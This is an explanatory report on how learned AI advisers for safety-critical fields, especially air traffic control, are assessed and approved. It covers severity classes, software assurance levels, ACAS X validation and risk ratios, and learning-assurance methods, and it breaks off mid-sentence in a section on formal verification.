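# Criteria for putting learned AI advisers into live use in safety-critical work

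## What is a learned advisory system, and who permits its live use?

A learned advisory system is software that uses a model fitted to data to recommend actions, which a human may accept or refuse. Air traffic services, hospitals and other operators whose mistakes can kill people have begun to use such systems in daily work. Before a system goes live, someone has to judge whether it is safe enough for the job, and someone has to have the power to reject it. Aviation handles both through formal procedures that are much older than the current wave of AI.

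A system is safety-critical when its failure can kill or injure people, or do damage on that scale. The software behind a controller's radar display is one example. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The label "AI" covers more than learned components. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, put two prototype AI agents through a simulator exam for trainee controllers. Neither agent learned how to control traffic from data. One follows rules that its builders took from interviews with experts, and the other searches for good flight paths with an optimisation algorithm.

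Aircraft already carry some software developed using machine learning. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* gives the example of ACAS X, the newest standard for the equipment that warns pilots of an imminent collision. Its designers replaced hand-built scenarios with risk models developed through machine learning. The roadmap also separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use, and it leaves "learning" AI to research for now. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, makes a similar distinction in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, which covers only models that developers freeze before approval.

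Engineers can check ordinary software against a written specification. For a learned component, the data are the specification, as the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains. That specification always has gaps, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. One image classifier meant to tell bears from dogs turned out to rely on snow in the background.

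Regulators therefore put weight on the operating domain, meaning the stated conditions under which a system may operate. For an air traffic tool, these might include the airspace, the weather, the traffic load and the types of aircraft. The conditions can depend on one another. For example, the permitted traffic load may fall when thunderstorms close part of the airspace. A system that works well inside its domain can perform worse outside it, even if the software has not changed. The National Academies describe medical imaging systems that were trained on a university hospital's patients and then made more errors at hospitals with a different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas.

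A hazardous error is a wrong or missing recommendation that could lead to harm if nobody corrects it. For example, in the air traffic control training course that Carvell and colleagues used, controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart sideways or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two aircraft are in conflict when their paths could break both limits at once. Suppose one aircraft is climbing towards the level of another that will cross its path. The controller can stop the climb 1,000 feet below that level, or turn the crossing aircraft so that it passes behind. An adviser makes a hazardous error if it recommends continuing the climb, or if it recommends nothing while the gap closes. Recommending a needlessly long detour is also a mistake, but not a hazardous one, because it only wastes fuel and time. An error counts as hazardous even if an alert controller catches it, because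 the definition applies to the software's advice, regardless of the controller's skill.

A safety case brings all this together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the National Academies cite as a good example, requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim. If the claim is that an adviser never recommends a climb through an occupied level, the evidence might be results from a million simulated conflicts, and the reasoning would have to explain why those conflicts resemble real ones. Because the argument covers only the stated use, a sound case for quiet night traffic does not justify using the system on a busy August afternoon.

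### Software that informs, recommends or acts

Software can inform, recommend or act. In the example of the climbing aircraft, software that informs would show the controller that the two aircraft will pass three miles apart in six minutes. Software that recommends would also propose an action, such as stopping the climb at a particular level. Software that acts would itself send the instruction to the cockpit, perhaps with a controller watching who can step in.

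An adviser is a system that recommends actions, which goes beyond common practice in air traffic control. Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that controllers' tools identify possible conflicts and predict flight paths, but the controller alone chooses what action to take.

The names of the roles do not show exactly where one ends and the next begins. EASA, which bases its scale of AI levels on the same division, counts software as informing even when it sorts or prioritises what the user sees, although a ranked list of conflicts already influences what the user attends to. Software is recommending when it helps the user choose between courses of action, even if it offers only some of the available options. Software that automatically carries out a choice counts as acting, even if a human made the choice.

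"Advisory" describes authority, which EASA defines as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval. An adviser has no authority, but it can still be high-risk, because risk depends on how bad the outcome could be and how likely it is, and authority determines neither. For example, a display has no authority, yet one that shows an aircraft's height wrong by 1,000 feet could cause a collision. Software that dims the cabin lights on its own endangers nobody. EASA therefore keeps authority and criticality as separate scales, and criticality sets the assurance level, the measure of how rigorous the software's development must be.

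A human check can itself be a strong safeguard. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation regulators, accepts a version of this argument for AI tools that approved aviation organisations use in their own work. It says a tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but does need it if people rely on the output without such a check.

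It therefore matters a great deal whether the human checks a recommendation independently. A radiologist who reads a scan before looking at the software's output does, but a busy controller who glances at a suggested heading and reads it out over the radio does not. The controller also has little time to check. Two airliners approaching head-on at 450 knots each close at 15 nautical miles a minute, so they would cover the 5-mile minimum separation in 20 seconds.

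People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag. A controller can refuse bad advice, but a missing recommendation is harder to handle because there is nothing to refuse. The EASA paper warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and it tells regulators to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions.

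### From offline tests to full use

An adviser can pass through five stages on its way into service, though a particular project may merge some or leave one out.

1. In offline tests, developers run the software on recorded or constructed cases and score its output against answers they already have.
2. In simulation, the recommendations alter an artificial version of the operation, so that testers can see what each one leads to.
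3. In shadow running, the software works on live data while the operator withholds its output from the people making the decisions.
4. In limited live use, staff see the recommendations and may follow them, within restrictions on place, hours or workload.
5. In full use, the operator lifts those restrictions and the adviser works throughout its operating domain, under continued monitoring.

An error can first reach a patient or an aircraft when the system moves from shadow running to limited live use. Earlier stages take time and money but put no member of the public at risk, which is a good reason to look for problems then.

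Project Bluebird, a British research partnership, shows how long the early stages can take. NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic services, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter have built a digital twin of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre handles. A digital twin is a simulation made from and checked against data from a specific real operation. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin that can draw on more than 20 million recorded flights and a live feed.

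The agents failed the NATS trainee exams on their first attempt, according to Richard Cannon, who leads the research at NATS and was interviewed for *Exploring the potential of AI* by CANSO, the air navigation industry's trade body. The team had shortened one agent's planning horizon so that it could keep up in real time, and the agent then struggled with long-term planning. Cannon attributed this to processing power and considered the underlying design sound.

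Shadow running was to come next. Aerospace America describes a plan to compare the agent's performance with that of human controllers at Swanwick, where the London centre has its operations floor. Cannon told IBTimes UK that the project aimed to reach this stage by the end of 2026. According to the same article, several years of operational trials with people were expected to follow before any provider considered a computer-controlled system.

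### Developer, operator and regulator

Three parties share the decision to put a system into live use. The developer builds the system and has to show that it does what it should. The operator, such as a hospital or an air traffic service, decides to use it, writes the procedures and trains the staff. The regulator can refuse either of them. The software itself carries no responsibility. In its roadmap, the FAA says to treat AI as an algorithm or a computer, and it holds the designer responsible unless the law assigns that duty to someone else.

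Regulators give two kinds of permission that people often confuse. Certification is an authority's finding that a product meets its safety requirements. Operational approval is permission for a particular operator to use a system in a particular place and manner. Certification is prominent in aviation. According to the FAA, a manufacturer that wants to add AI to an aircraft with a standard airworthiness certificate must have the aircraft certified again.

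European air traffic control has both kinds of permission. EU rules adopted in 2023 provide for certifying air traffic equipment or, in some cases, formally declaring that it conforms. Separately, according to EASA, a provider that wants to change its "functional system" must get the competent authority's approval for the complete change. The functional system includes procedures and personnel as well as hardware and software.

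A certificate therefore can't show whether a tool is suitable for a given control room. The same certified adviser might suit a centre that has retrained its controllers but not one that is short of staff and manages more complex airspace. Conversely, an operator can prepare its staff perfectly and still have no way to find a flaw deep in a supplier's model.

In the UK, NATS runs the en-route service and a separate body, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), regulates it. The CAA's oversight extends to the syllabus for new controllers. When NATS took on new airspace design duties in May 2026, its licence changed following a CAA decision (NATS, 2026). The CAA is still working out its approach to AI. Its listed tasks for 2026/27 include mapping where the industry uses AI and identifying gaps and overlaps in the existing rules.

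In the US, the FAA oversees air traffic services and also provides them through its Air Traffic Organization, which runs the control centres. The FAA's *Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service* page explains that the agency set up this office in May 2004 to oversee the Air Traffic Organization independently. The new office accepted the existing airspace system as its baseline. AIN (2026), an aviation news service, reports that a January 2026 reorganisation moved the former safety organisation's oversight and certification work to a new Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Organization. The separation is still internal, so the office that wants a US air traffic tool such as SMART and the office that can object to it belong to the same agency.

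How much this matters is debatable. The FAA presents its new structure, which has a single safety management system for the whole agency, as a way to share safety data that was held in separate offices, and direct access to operating data is an advantage for an overseer. An outside regulator has to get its evidence from the organisation it regulates, and needs staff who can understand it. But it can refuse permission without having to answer for the modernisation timetable, which the FAA's leadership is responsible for along with safety.

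The FAA's publications leave the same gap. Its AI roadmap covers aircraft and related systems, and in 2024 the agency was still developing a separate strategy for its wider uses of AI.

### An invented adviser for one sector

The adviser in this example and its numbers are invented. It serves one en-route sector, a block of airspace that aircraft cross after climbing from one airport and before descending to another. Sectors are the basic units of controller responsibility. Pepper and colleagues count 32 sectors in the London centre's airspace, and supervisors combine these into 5 to 15 groups depending on traffic. One tactical controller normally manages each group, often alongside a planning controller.

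The invented adviser reads radar tracks, flight plans, the instructions already in force and the wind forecast. Its learned component was trained on years of recorded traffic, and the developer has frozen it. When it predicts a conflict, it displays one suggested new heading, level or speed for one aircraft. The tactical controller either speaks that instruction to the pilot or does something else, and instructions reach aircraft only by the controller's voice.

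The adviser makes 20 suggestions an hour for 10 hours a day, which is 200 a day and, if it runs every day, 73,000 a year. Its failure rate is how often hazardous errors occur, either per suggestion or per hour, and the hourly figure is 20 times the per-suggestion figure. The unit affects how rare errors seem. One hazardous error in 10,000 suggestions is the same as one every 500 working hours, or about seven a year in this sector. The 20 suggestions don't include those the adviser should have made but didn't, so each conflict that called for a suggestion and got none must also be counted as a failure.

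## How is conventional safety-critical software approved and released?

For software that programmers write by hand, approvers first consider how much harm a failure could do, then use that to decide how carefully the programmers must work. They don't start with an estimate of how often the program will fail, mostly because nobody could make one.

Air traffic centres already use conventional programs that warn a controller when two aircraft are getting too close. Before anyone writes the code for such an alert, engineers carry out a hazard analysis, in which they list the ways it could fail and trace each one to its worst outcome. The alert might miss a real conflict, or give so many false warnings that controllers start to ignore it. It might also freeze while its display still looks normal, which is worse than an obvious breakdown because nobody knows to compensate. The engineers then give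 each failure a severity class based on the worst harm it could credibly cause. The class determines how rare that failure must be in the complete system and which assurance level the software developers must work to.

The developers write requirements, a design and code, and keep records as evidence. They test the finished system against its requirements, usually on their own premises. The air traffic service then tries it at a real site with that site's radars, procedures and staff. The last step is commissioning, when the service formally decides to rely on the system for live traffic. The National Academies describe a similar sequence for safety-critical systems in general, with monitoring throughout the system's life. Projects repeat parts of the sequence because a site trial can reveal a hazard that nobody listed at the start.

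### Severity classes and their numbers

The best-known targets come from aircraft certification. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failures on large aeroplanes into five classes and sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for four of them. The table also lists the matching software levels from DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, and DO-278A, its counterpart for ground-based air traffic systems.

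| Severity class | Typical worst effect | Ceiling per flight hour | DO-178C level | DO-278A level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | A | AL1 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 10⁻⁷ | B | AL2 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | AL3 |
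| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, discomfort | 10⁻³ | D | AL5 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E | AL6 |

DO-278A has one more level, AL4, which falls between AL3 and AL5 and has no airborne equivalent.

The ceilings are easier to understand across a whole fleet. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, the fleet flies 75 million hours. A catastrophic failure that occurs at its ceiling rate has about a 7% chance of happening in that time. At their own ceiling rates, a hazardous failure would happen seven or eight times on average, and a major one 750 times, or three times for every four aircraft.

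The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a broader target. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the aim was less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. Dividing that rate equally among an assumed 100 or so potentially fatal failure conditions in a large aircraft gives one per billion hours for each. The 100 is a round assumption, so the target is less precise than it looks. The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and it generally considers a calculation alone insufficient to show that a failure is this improbable.

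In the same guidance, the FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on crew errors. If the crew will recognise a warning and can respond without excessive workload, the analyst may assume that they respond correctly. If not, the task or the system may have to change. This matters for advisers because it means a manufacturer can't argue that pilots catch 99% of a system's mistakes and use that to justify a target a hundred times looser.

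Many other industries start from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with one set of target failure rates for functions that run continuously or often, such as railway signalling, and another for functions that are rarely needed, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous or frequent use) | Chance of failing when needed (rare demands) |
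|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

### Software gets a level instead of a failure rate

These numbers all apply to a complete system or safety function. Engineers can put a failure rate on a relay because relays wear out at random and manufacturers have records of thousands of them. A program doesn't wear out, but every copy contains the same mistakes. Each mistake produces the same wrong result whenever the inputs that trigger it occur, so running the program on two identical computers doesn't protect against it.

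The FAA still accepts exhaustive testing for a simple system. For a complex one, it recognises that exhaustive testing may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the system's possible states, or impractical, because there would be too many tests. Developers may then use "development assurance", which means disciplined methods for preventing and finding mistakes, applied more rigorously where a failure would do more harm.

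DO-178C sets out that rigour as a list of objectives. Developers must meet 26 of them at level D, 62 at level C, 69 at level B and 71 at level A, while level E has none. At the higher levels, someone independent must check more of the work. Meeting the objectives doesn't establish a failure rate for the software, so people following the standard may not use 10⁻⁹ as the failure rate of a level A program in a safety calculation. Similarly, under IEC 61508, the hardware has to meet the numerical failure rates, while the software developers follow the techniques that the standard recommends for the level.

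### What the evidence can rule out

Requirements tracing links each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests that check those lines, and the test results. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, explain that the links have to work in both directions. Engineers follow them forwards to find requirements that nobody implemented, and backwards to find code that serves no requirement, such as a leftover test function that could switch on in flight. Tracing can't show whether a requirement was a bad idea in the first place.

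Independent review means somebody other than the author checks the work. If a programmer misreads "less than 1,000 feet" as "1,000 feet or less", their own tests will probably contain the same mistake. A second reader has a fair chance of noticing it, unless the wording misleads them too.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Here is a very crude version of the conflict alert:

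```
warn = False
if miles_apart < 5 and feet_apart < 1000:
    warn = True
```

At level C, the tests must run every statement. A single test with two aircraft 3 miles and 500 feet apart meets this requirement. At level B, every decision must also come out both true and false, so the tester adds a second test with two aircraft 8 miles and 2,000 feet apart.

Suppose the programmer typed `or` instead of `and`. Both tests still pass, yet the program will warn about any two aircraft at similar heights, however far apart they are. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the result by itself. The tester therefore needs one pair of aircraft 8 miles and 500 feet apart and another 3 miles and 2,000 feet apart. The faulty program warns about both pairs when it should warn about neither, so the tests fail.

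The corrected program passes every coverage check but is still useless for its job, because it compares the aircraft's present positions without predicting their future ones. Two airliners approaching head-on would be about 20 seconds from collision when the warning came. Coverage checks can't detect the missing prediction because they only examine code that exists.

### Diligence and reliability

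None of this evidence measures how often the software fails, so it can be criticized for showing diligence more than reliability. From level B to level A, for example, the permitted probability of the failure drops by a factor of 100, while the number of objectives rises from 69 to 71. Level A also requires stricter coverage and more independent checking, but it's hard to see what measurement could show that these additions make software a hundred times safer.

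Defenders of conventional approval usually argue that failure rates can't be measured directly. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, far longer than anyone can test, and less extreme targets face the same statistical problem. Defenders can also point out that software failures start as human mistakes, so work that finds such mistakes reduces failures even if nobody can say by how much. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) defines assurance as "justified confidence" that a product can be relied upon, which is a more modest and more defensible claim than a failure rate.

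The reply is convincing for mistakes made between the requirement and the code. It is much weaker when the requirement or the severity class is wrong, as it was for the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, as its requirements specified. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as only "major" because it assumed pilots would recognise and counter it within seconds. Two crashes killed 346 people, and better coding evidence would not have prevented them. Congress passed a certification reform law in 2020, and the FAA's 2024 guidance follows the law's instruction to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of how quickly pilots respond to them.

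### From the factory to the control room

A safety assessment of the change comes first, because a conflict alert can meet every requirement and still be dangerous if its window covers the symbols for the aircraft it warns about. Controllers, engineers and safety staff review the hazards again for the control room where the software will be used, asking what each person would notice and who would act.

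In operational testing, working controllers then use the system to handle realistic traffic in a test room. The supplier's tests have already shown that the system meets its requirements, but the controllers can find out whether those requirements were right, particularly when a radar fails or a thunderstorm closes half the sector.

The service then picks a first site, where the new system initially runs in shadow mode alongside the old one. Live use may start with a few quiet hours at night, then extend to longer periods and heavier traffic. The old system stays available as a fallback and must receive current data throughout, so that controllers don't switch back to an out-of-date picture. Controllers also have to practise the switch before they need it. Keeping two systems running is expensive, so managers have an incentive to end this period early.

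The release process ends with commissioning, with the regulator's approval where the law requires it. Later sites go through a shorter version. The decision to commission a system has to cover staffing, maintenance and unresolved faults, because the system can be ready before the people who must repair it are.

The FAA went through this process with ERAM, the system that processes radar and flight data at its en-route centres. At the first sites, Salt Lake City and Seattle, controllers found faults, including flight data attached to the wrong aircraft, and returned to the old system while engineers made repairs. The FAA had planned to finish all 20 centres by the end of 2010 but finished in 2015. The delay was costly, but trying the system at two sites first kept those faults out of the other 18.

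### ACAS X, the closest precedent for an adviser

Like its predecessor, TCAS, the collision-avoidance system ACAS X monitors nearby aircraft and recommends that the pilot climb, descend or level off when a collision may be less than a minute away. Unlike control-room staff using an adviser, pilots must follow these recommendations at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, even if a controller has told them to do something else.

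Although TCAS only advises pilots, Maggard (2023), in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a presentation for the FAA, lists missing and incorrect advisories as hazardous and false ones as major. Software whose failure could cause a missing or incorrect advisory without any warning must meet level B. The FAA tolerates a higher failure probability than usual for that level because pilots can also look out of the window and controllers also keep aircraft apart, but it does not let those protections reduce the class to minor. According to Maggard, some manufacturers and certification offices had nevertheless rated a loss of TCAS without warning as minor or as having no safety effect. In 2006 two aircraft collided over Brazil after the crew of one failed to notice that its transponder and TCAS were off, and everyone aboard the other died.

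#### How its designers built and tested it

Experts wrote the TCAS rules by hand, and changing them was slow. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that a small set of changes, known as version 7.1, took nearly six years. The designers of ACAS X instead built a mathematical model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, including the uncertainty in both. They assigned a penalty to each bad outcome, high for a near-collision and lower for an unnecessary alert or a reversed instruction. A computer then calculated the action with the lowest expected penalty for each situation and stored the results in a table. In flight, the system estimates the situation once a second and looks up the action.

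Optimisation still left a lot to human judgement. Holland and colleagues went through nine versions in fifteen months. The first three gave fewer alerts than TCAS overall but more of the disruptive climb and descend instructions, so the team changed the costs. ACAS X is an imperfect precedent for a component fitted directly to recorded decisions, because its logic comes from a model and chosen costs. Engineers can also look up any entry in its table, which is harder with the neural networks that researchers have used to compress the tables of ACAS Xu, a version for drones.

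Recorded data play a larger part in the tests. Kochenderfer (2008) describes how researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory used US radar recordings to build an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft come close to each other. The model captures how features of an encounter are related, such as which climb rates are likely at a given height. Researchers can use it to generate as many artificial encounters as they need. Real encounters are too rare, since an aircraft in core European airspace receives an advisory about once every 7,259 flight hours, and most of those aircraft would have missed each other without it.

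#### The risk ratio

The main safety measure for these systems is a simple fraction:

risk ratio = probability of a near mid-air collision with the system ÷ probability without it

In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same moment. A risk ratio of 5% means 5 near-collisions remain for every 100 that would have happened without the system. A ratio above 100% would mean the system makes flying more dangerous.

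In millions of simulated US encounters, Holland and colleagues found a risk ratio of 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X, a reduction of 59%. They also separated near-collisions that the system failed to prevent from those it caused by moving an aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely. Those caused by ACAS X made up 0.81 of its 1.48 percentage points, so more than half of the small remaining risk came from the system's own advice. Anyone evaluating an adviser needs this split, because an adviser can introduce harm that a good overall average doesn't show.

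European tests gave a smaller improvement. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) put the risk ratio at 3.7% to 4.2% for ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, and at about 4.9% for TCAS. In the simulated traffic, 3,835 near-collisions would have happened without either system, about 188 with TCAS, and roughly 142 to 161 with ACAS Xa. The US and European studies used different traffic and different versions of the logic. A risk ratio calculated for one airspace and set of assumptions may therefore not apply to another.

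EUROCONTROL's main safety tests used 9 million artificial encounters, equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. The underlying model drew on 12 million hours of European radar data, but only 22,876 recorded encounters were close enough to use in its safety version. More simulation runs reduce the statistical noise in the result but can't add kinds of encounter that the recordings lacked.

EUROCONTROL also looked mainly for measures on which the new system did worse, which is a better test than collecting successes. It found that between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, with maximum sensor error and against aircraft that don't broadcast their position, ACAS Xa appeared 39% less safe than TCAS, with 94% confidence. The researchers traced this to cases where one aircraft chases another vertically and ACAS Xa tells a pilot to level off after crossing the other's height. They still recommended accepting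 the system because it was safer overall, and much safer when one pilot ignored an advisory. That is a reasonable trade, though it leaves some flights slightly worse off.

#### Pilots who don't follow the advice

The published ratios above assume that pilots do as they are told, and many don't. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), a study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, cites US airport data in which pilots followed only 62% of initial climb or descend advisories. Validation studies usually allow for this with a weighted average:

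P = R × P(everyone follows) + (1 − R) × P(one crew doesn't)

Here P is the probability of a near-collision and R is the share of advisories that pilots follow. Suppose that 2 in 100 dangerous encounters end in a near-collision when everyone follows the advice, and 20 in 100 when one crew doesn't (both numbers are invented). With R at 62%, the average is 8.8 in 100. Improving the software to halve the rate when everyone follows the advice, from 2 to 1 in 100, lowers the average only to 8.2, while raising R to 90% lowers it to 3.8.

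The Dutch study's own simulations, which also varied how quickly and strongly pilots reacted, support the same conclusion. Pilots' failure to respond affected the risk far more than the choice between TCAS and a development version of ACAS Xa. The study also found that the usual methods often underestimate the chance of a near-collision, more so for ACAS Xa than for TCAS. Some of ACAS Xa's published advantage may therefore come from how researchers calculated it.

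#### From prototype to permission

The FAA planned a proof-of-concept flight test for August 2013 to try the logic on real aircraft with real sensors. Such a test can show that the equipment works in the air, but it includes far too few staged encounters to measure a risk ratio.

A published standard then set the requirements for manufacturers' equipment. It appeared in September 2018, nine years after the FAA began formal research, according to Bianco's *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*. The first manufacturers to build from it ran into problems, and EUROCAE's *ED-256 Ch. 1* changed both the requirements and the tests in the European edition to correct them.

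Permission to use the system took longer still. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation body, added ACAS Xa to its standards in November 2022. EASA's *Opinion No 03/2024* (2024) proposed allowing its voluntary use in European airspace, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) allowed it the following February. Bianco writes that commercial aircraft have used ACAS X for years, but Maggard reported that, as of September 2023, the FAA had not approved any equipment under its ACAS Xa standard and nobody had applied.

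Sixteen years of work did not test every part of ACAS Xa equally well. The logic that chooses the advice was simulated for the equivalent of billions of flight hours, while the part that tracks other aircraft was tested on only tens of thousands of hours of data, often from flight trials. EUROCONTROL therefore wants airlines' use of the system monitored for as long as it is in service. Two recent faults in TCAS equipment escaped careful validation, and finding and fixing them took more than a year.

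## Which checks stop working when a component is learned?

Unlike the ACAS X table, a neural network has no entries for an engineer to look up. It turns inputs into outputs through layers of weighted sums, and a training program adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. Hazard analysis and tests of the complete system still work when a product contains such a network. Most of the checks in between stop working because they depend on a person being able to read the design.

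### Requirements, tracing and coverage

The developer of the invented en-route adviser can write a requirement that it never suggest a climb through an occupied level. But most of its job, such as choosing which aircraft to turn and how early, is defined only by years of recorded traffic. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes such behaviour as emerging from training instead of from "shall" statements. Competent controllers rarely let aircraft get close to each other, so the recordings contain the fewest examples of the situations where good advice matters most.

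Requirements tracing also stops working, because nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves, or find a weight that serves none. A small network may have 13,000 weights, and nearly all of them contribute to every answer. A second engineer can usefully review the data and the training program, but will learn almost nothing from reading the weights.

Engineers can still calculate structural coverage, but the result stops meaning much. Here is one unit of a network, with invented weights:

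```
total = 0.83 * miles_apart - 0.27 * minutes_to_crossing + 0.41
signal = max(0, total)
```

One test runs both lines, and it would still run both if training had produced 8.3 instead of 0.83. A full network repeats these lines hundreds or thousands of times with different numbers, and Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can reach 100% coverage. Testing two conditions separately exposed the mistyped `or` in the conflict alert, but the network has no separate conditions to test.

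Sudden changes in output are also harder to find in a learned component. In ordinary software, an alert might start flashing when the distance drops from 5.0 to 4.9 miles, but a programmer set that boundary, so a tester knows to try both sides of it. A network's boundaries result from training, and no document lists them for the tester. A 25-foot change in reported height, the smallest step that many aircraft transmit, could change the network's output from "stop the climb" to no suggestion.

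### Evidence about data and behaviour

EASA uses "learning assurance" in place of reading the design. This is planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process, and to show that the result performs at a specified level, copes with new inputs and tolerates small disturbances. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and the matching tests going up the right. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. The team derives the learned component's requirements from those of the whole system, collects and checks data, then trains and verifies a model. It converts that model into the software that will run in operation, verifies it again, and returns to ordinary integration testing.

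The University of York's method, AMLAS, covers mostly the same topics but produces a safety case for the learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through its six stages with a camera system that detects stop signs for a self-driving car.

| AMLAS stage | What the team has to establish | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
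| 1. Scoping | What the component must do for the whole system to be safe | Detect a sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres |
| 2. Requirements | Measures that a model can meet or miss | A precision score of at least 0.90 in all listed conditions |
| 3. Data | That the data suit those requirements | Remove foreign signs, add images of heavy rain |
| 4. Learning | That the choice of model and training was sound | Start from a proven detector and log each decision |
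| 5. Verification | That the model works on data its developers never used | Test on fog, low light and partly hidden signs |
| 6. Deployment | That it still works in the real system | Repeat the tests on the car's own computer |

The operating domain has to come first, because every later claim applies only inside it. Turning a safety need into a number is harder than it looks in the table. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds, or 180 frames of ordinary video. Missing a sign in 5% of those frames means missing it in nine, which does little harm if they are scattered. But if the 95% is an average over all signs, a detector could also reach it by detecting nineteen signs in every frame and missing the twentieth entirely.

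An overall accuracy figure also counts all wrong answers equally. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, built a network that identifies which device someone has plugged into an aircraft's lighting system. Confusing two colours of light has no safety effect, but mistaking another device for a light and powering it could start a fire, which they class as catastrophic. An adviser's score likewise has to separate hazardous errors from those that only cause needless detours.

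#### Data requirements

AMLAS includes checks that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the stop-sign example, the images came from Germany, so the team had to remove signs that don't exist on British roads. Completeness takes the most work. Paterson and colleagues list six features that affect the camera, including rain, fog and damage to the sign, with three or four settings each, which gives 1,728 combinations. Some can't occur, but a hundred images of each of the rest could still mean well over 100,000 images of one type of sign. An air traffic adviser has more features than that, and its developers can't stage a thunderstorm that closes half a sector during a radar failure to collect data.

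The team then divides the data into three sets. Developers train and tune the model on the first and compare candidate models on the second. They don't get access to the third, which is for verification, until they think the model is ready. Traffic recordings are easy to divide wrongly. If a developer shuffles individual radar readings, two readings from the same encounter, four seconds apart, can end up in different sets. The model then scores well on data nearly identical to what it was trained on. Dividing by whole days or months avoids this.

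Paterson and colleagues want the verification set to contain a larger share of difficult cases than real life does. This is a good way to find faults, but a model's error rate on such a set doesn't estimate its error rate in service.

#### New inputs and small disturbances

Generalisation means performing well on inputs that weren't in the training data. If a model is wrong on 0.2% of its training cases and 1.5% of new ones, the gap is 1.3 percentage points, and EASA asks for a numerical limit on this gap. Mathematicians can derive limits from a model's complexity and the amount of data, but for large networks these are often too loose to be useful, so in practice the evidence comes mostly from independent tests.

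Robustness tests deliberately vary the inputs. For the adviser, testers might shift every reported height by 25 feet, delay a radar track by a few seconds or change the forecast wind, and then check whether any suggestion becomes dangerous. In York's illustration, the sign detector falls below its required score when an artificial fog setting passes 0.5. A graph of scores doesn't show how that setting compares with real fog, so someone must separately show that 0.5 represents thicker fog than the car will be allowed to drive in.

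#### The model that actually runs

Developers often train a model on powerful machines and then compress it to fit the equipment on site, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits. The compressed version can behave differently, so EASA's process and AMLAS require evidence about that version. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers have to test the integrated system to check whether it still matches the trained model, because testing the separate pieces of software can't show this.

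Deployment can also reveal a hazard that nobody listed. According to Paterson and colleagues, the developers of a tool that helps diagnose prostate cancer had to revise their hazard analysis after the tool went into clinical use, because it could correctly report cancer and still mark too little of the affected tissue.

### What a mathematical proof can cover

Testing checks a network's behaviour on a sample of inputs, while formal verification can prove that a property holds for every input in a defined range. The best-known example concerns ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones, which recommends turns. Its table took up more than two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 networks to reproduce it in about three megabytes. Each network receives the other aircraft's distance, direction and relative heading, along with both aircraft's speeds. It then scores five options: clear of conflict,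 weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn and strong right turn.

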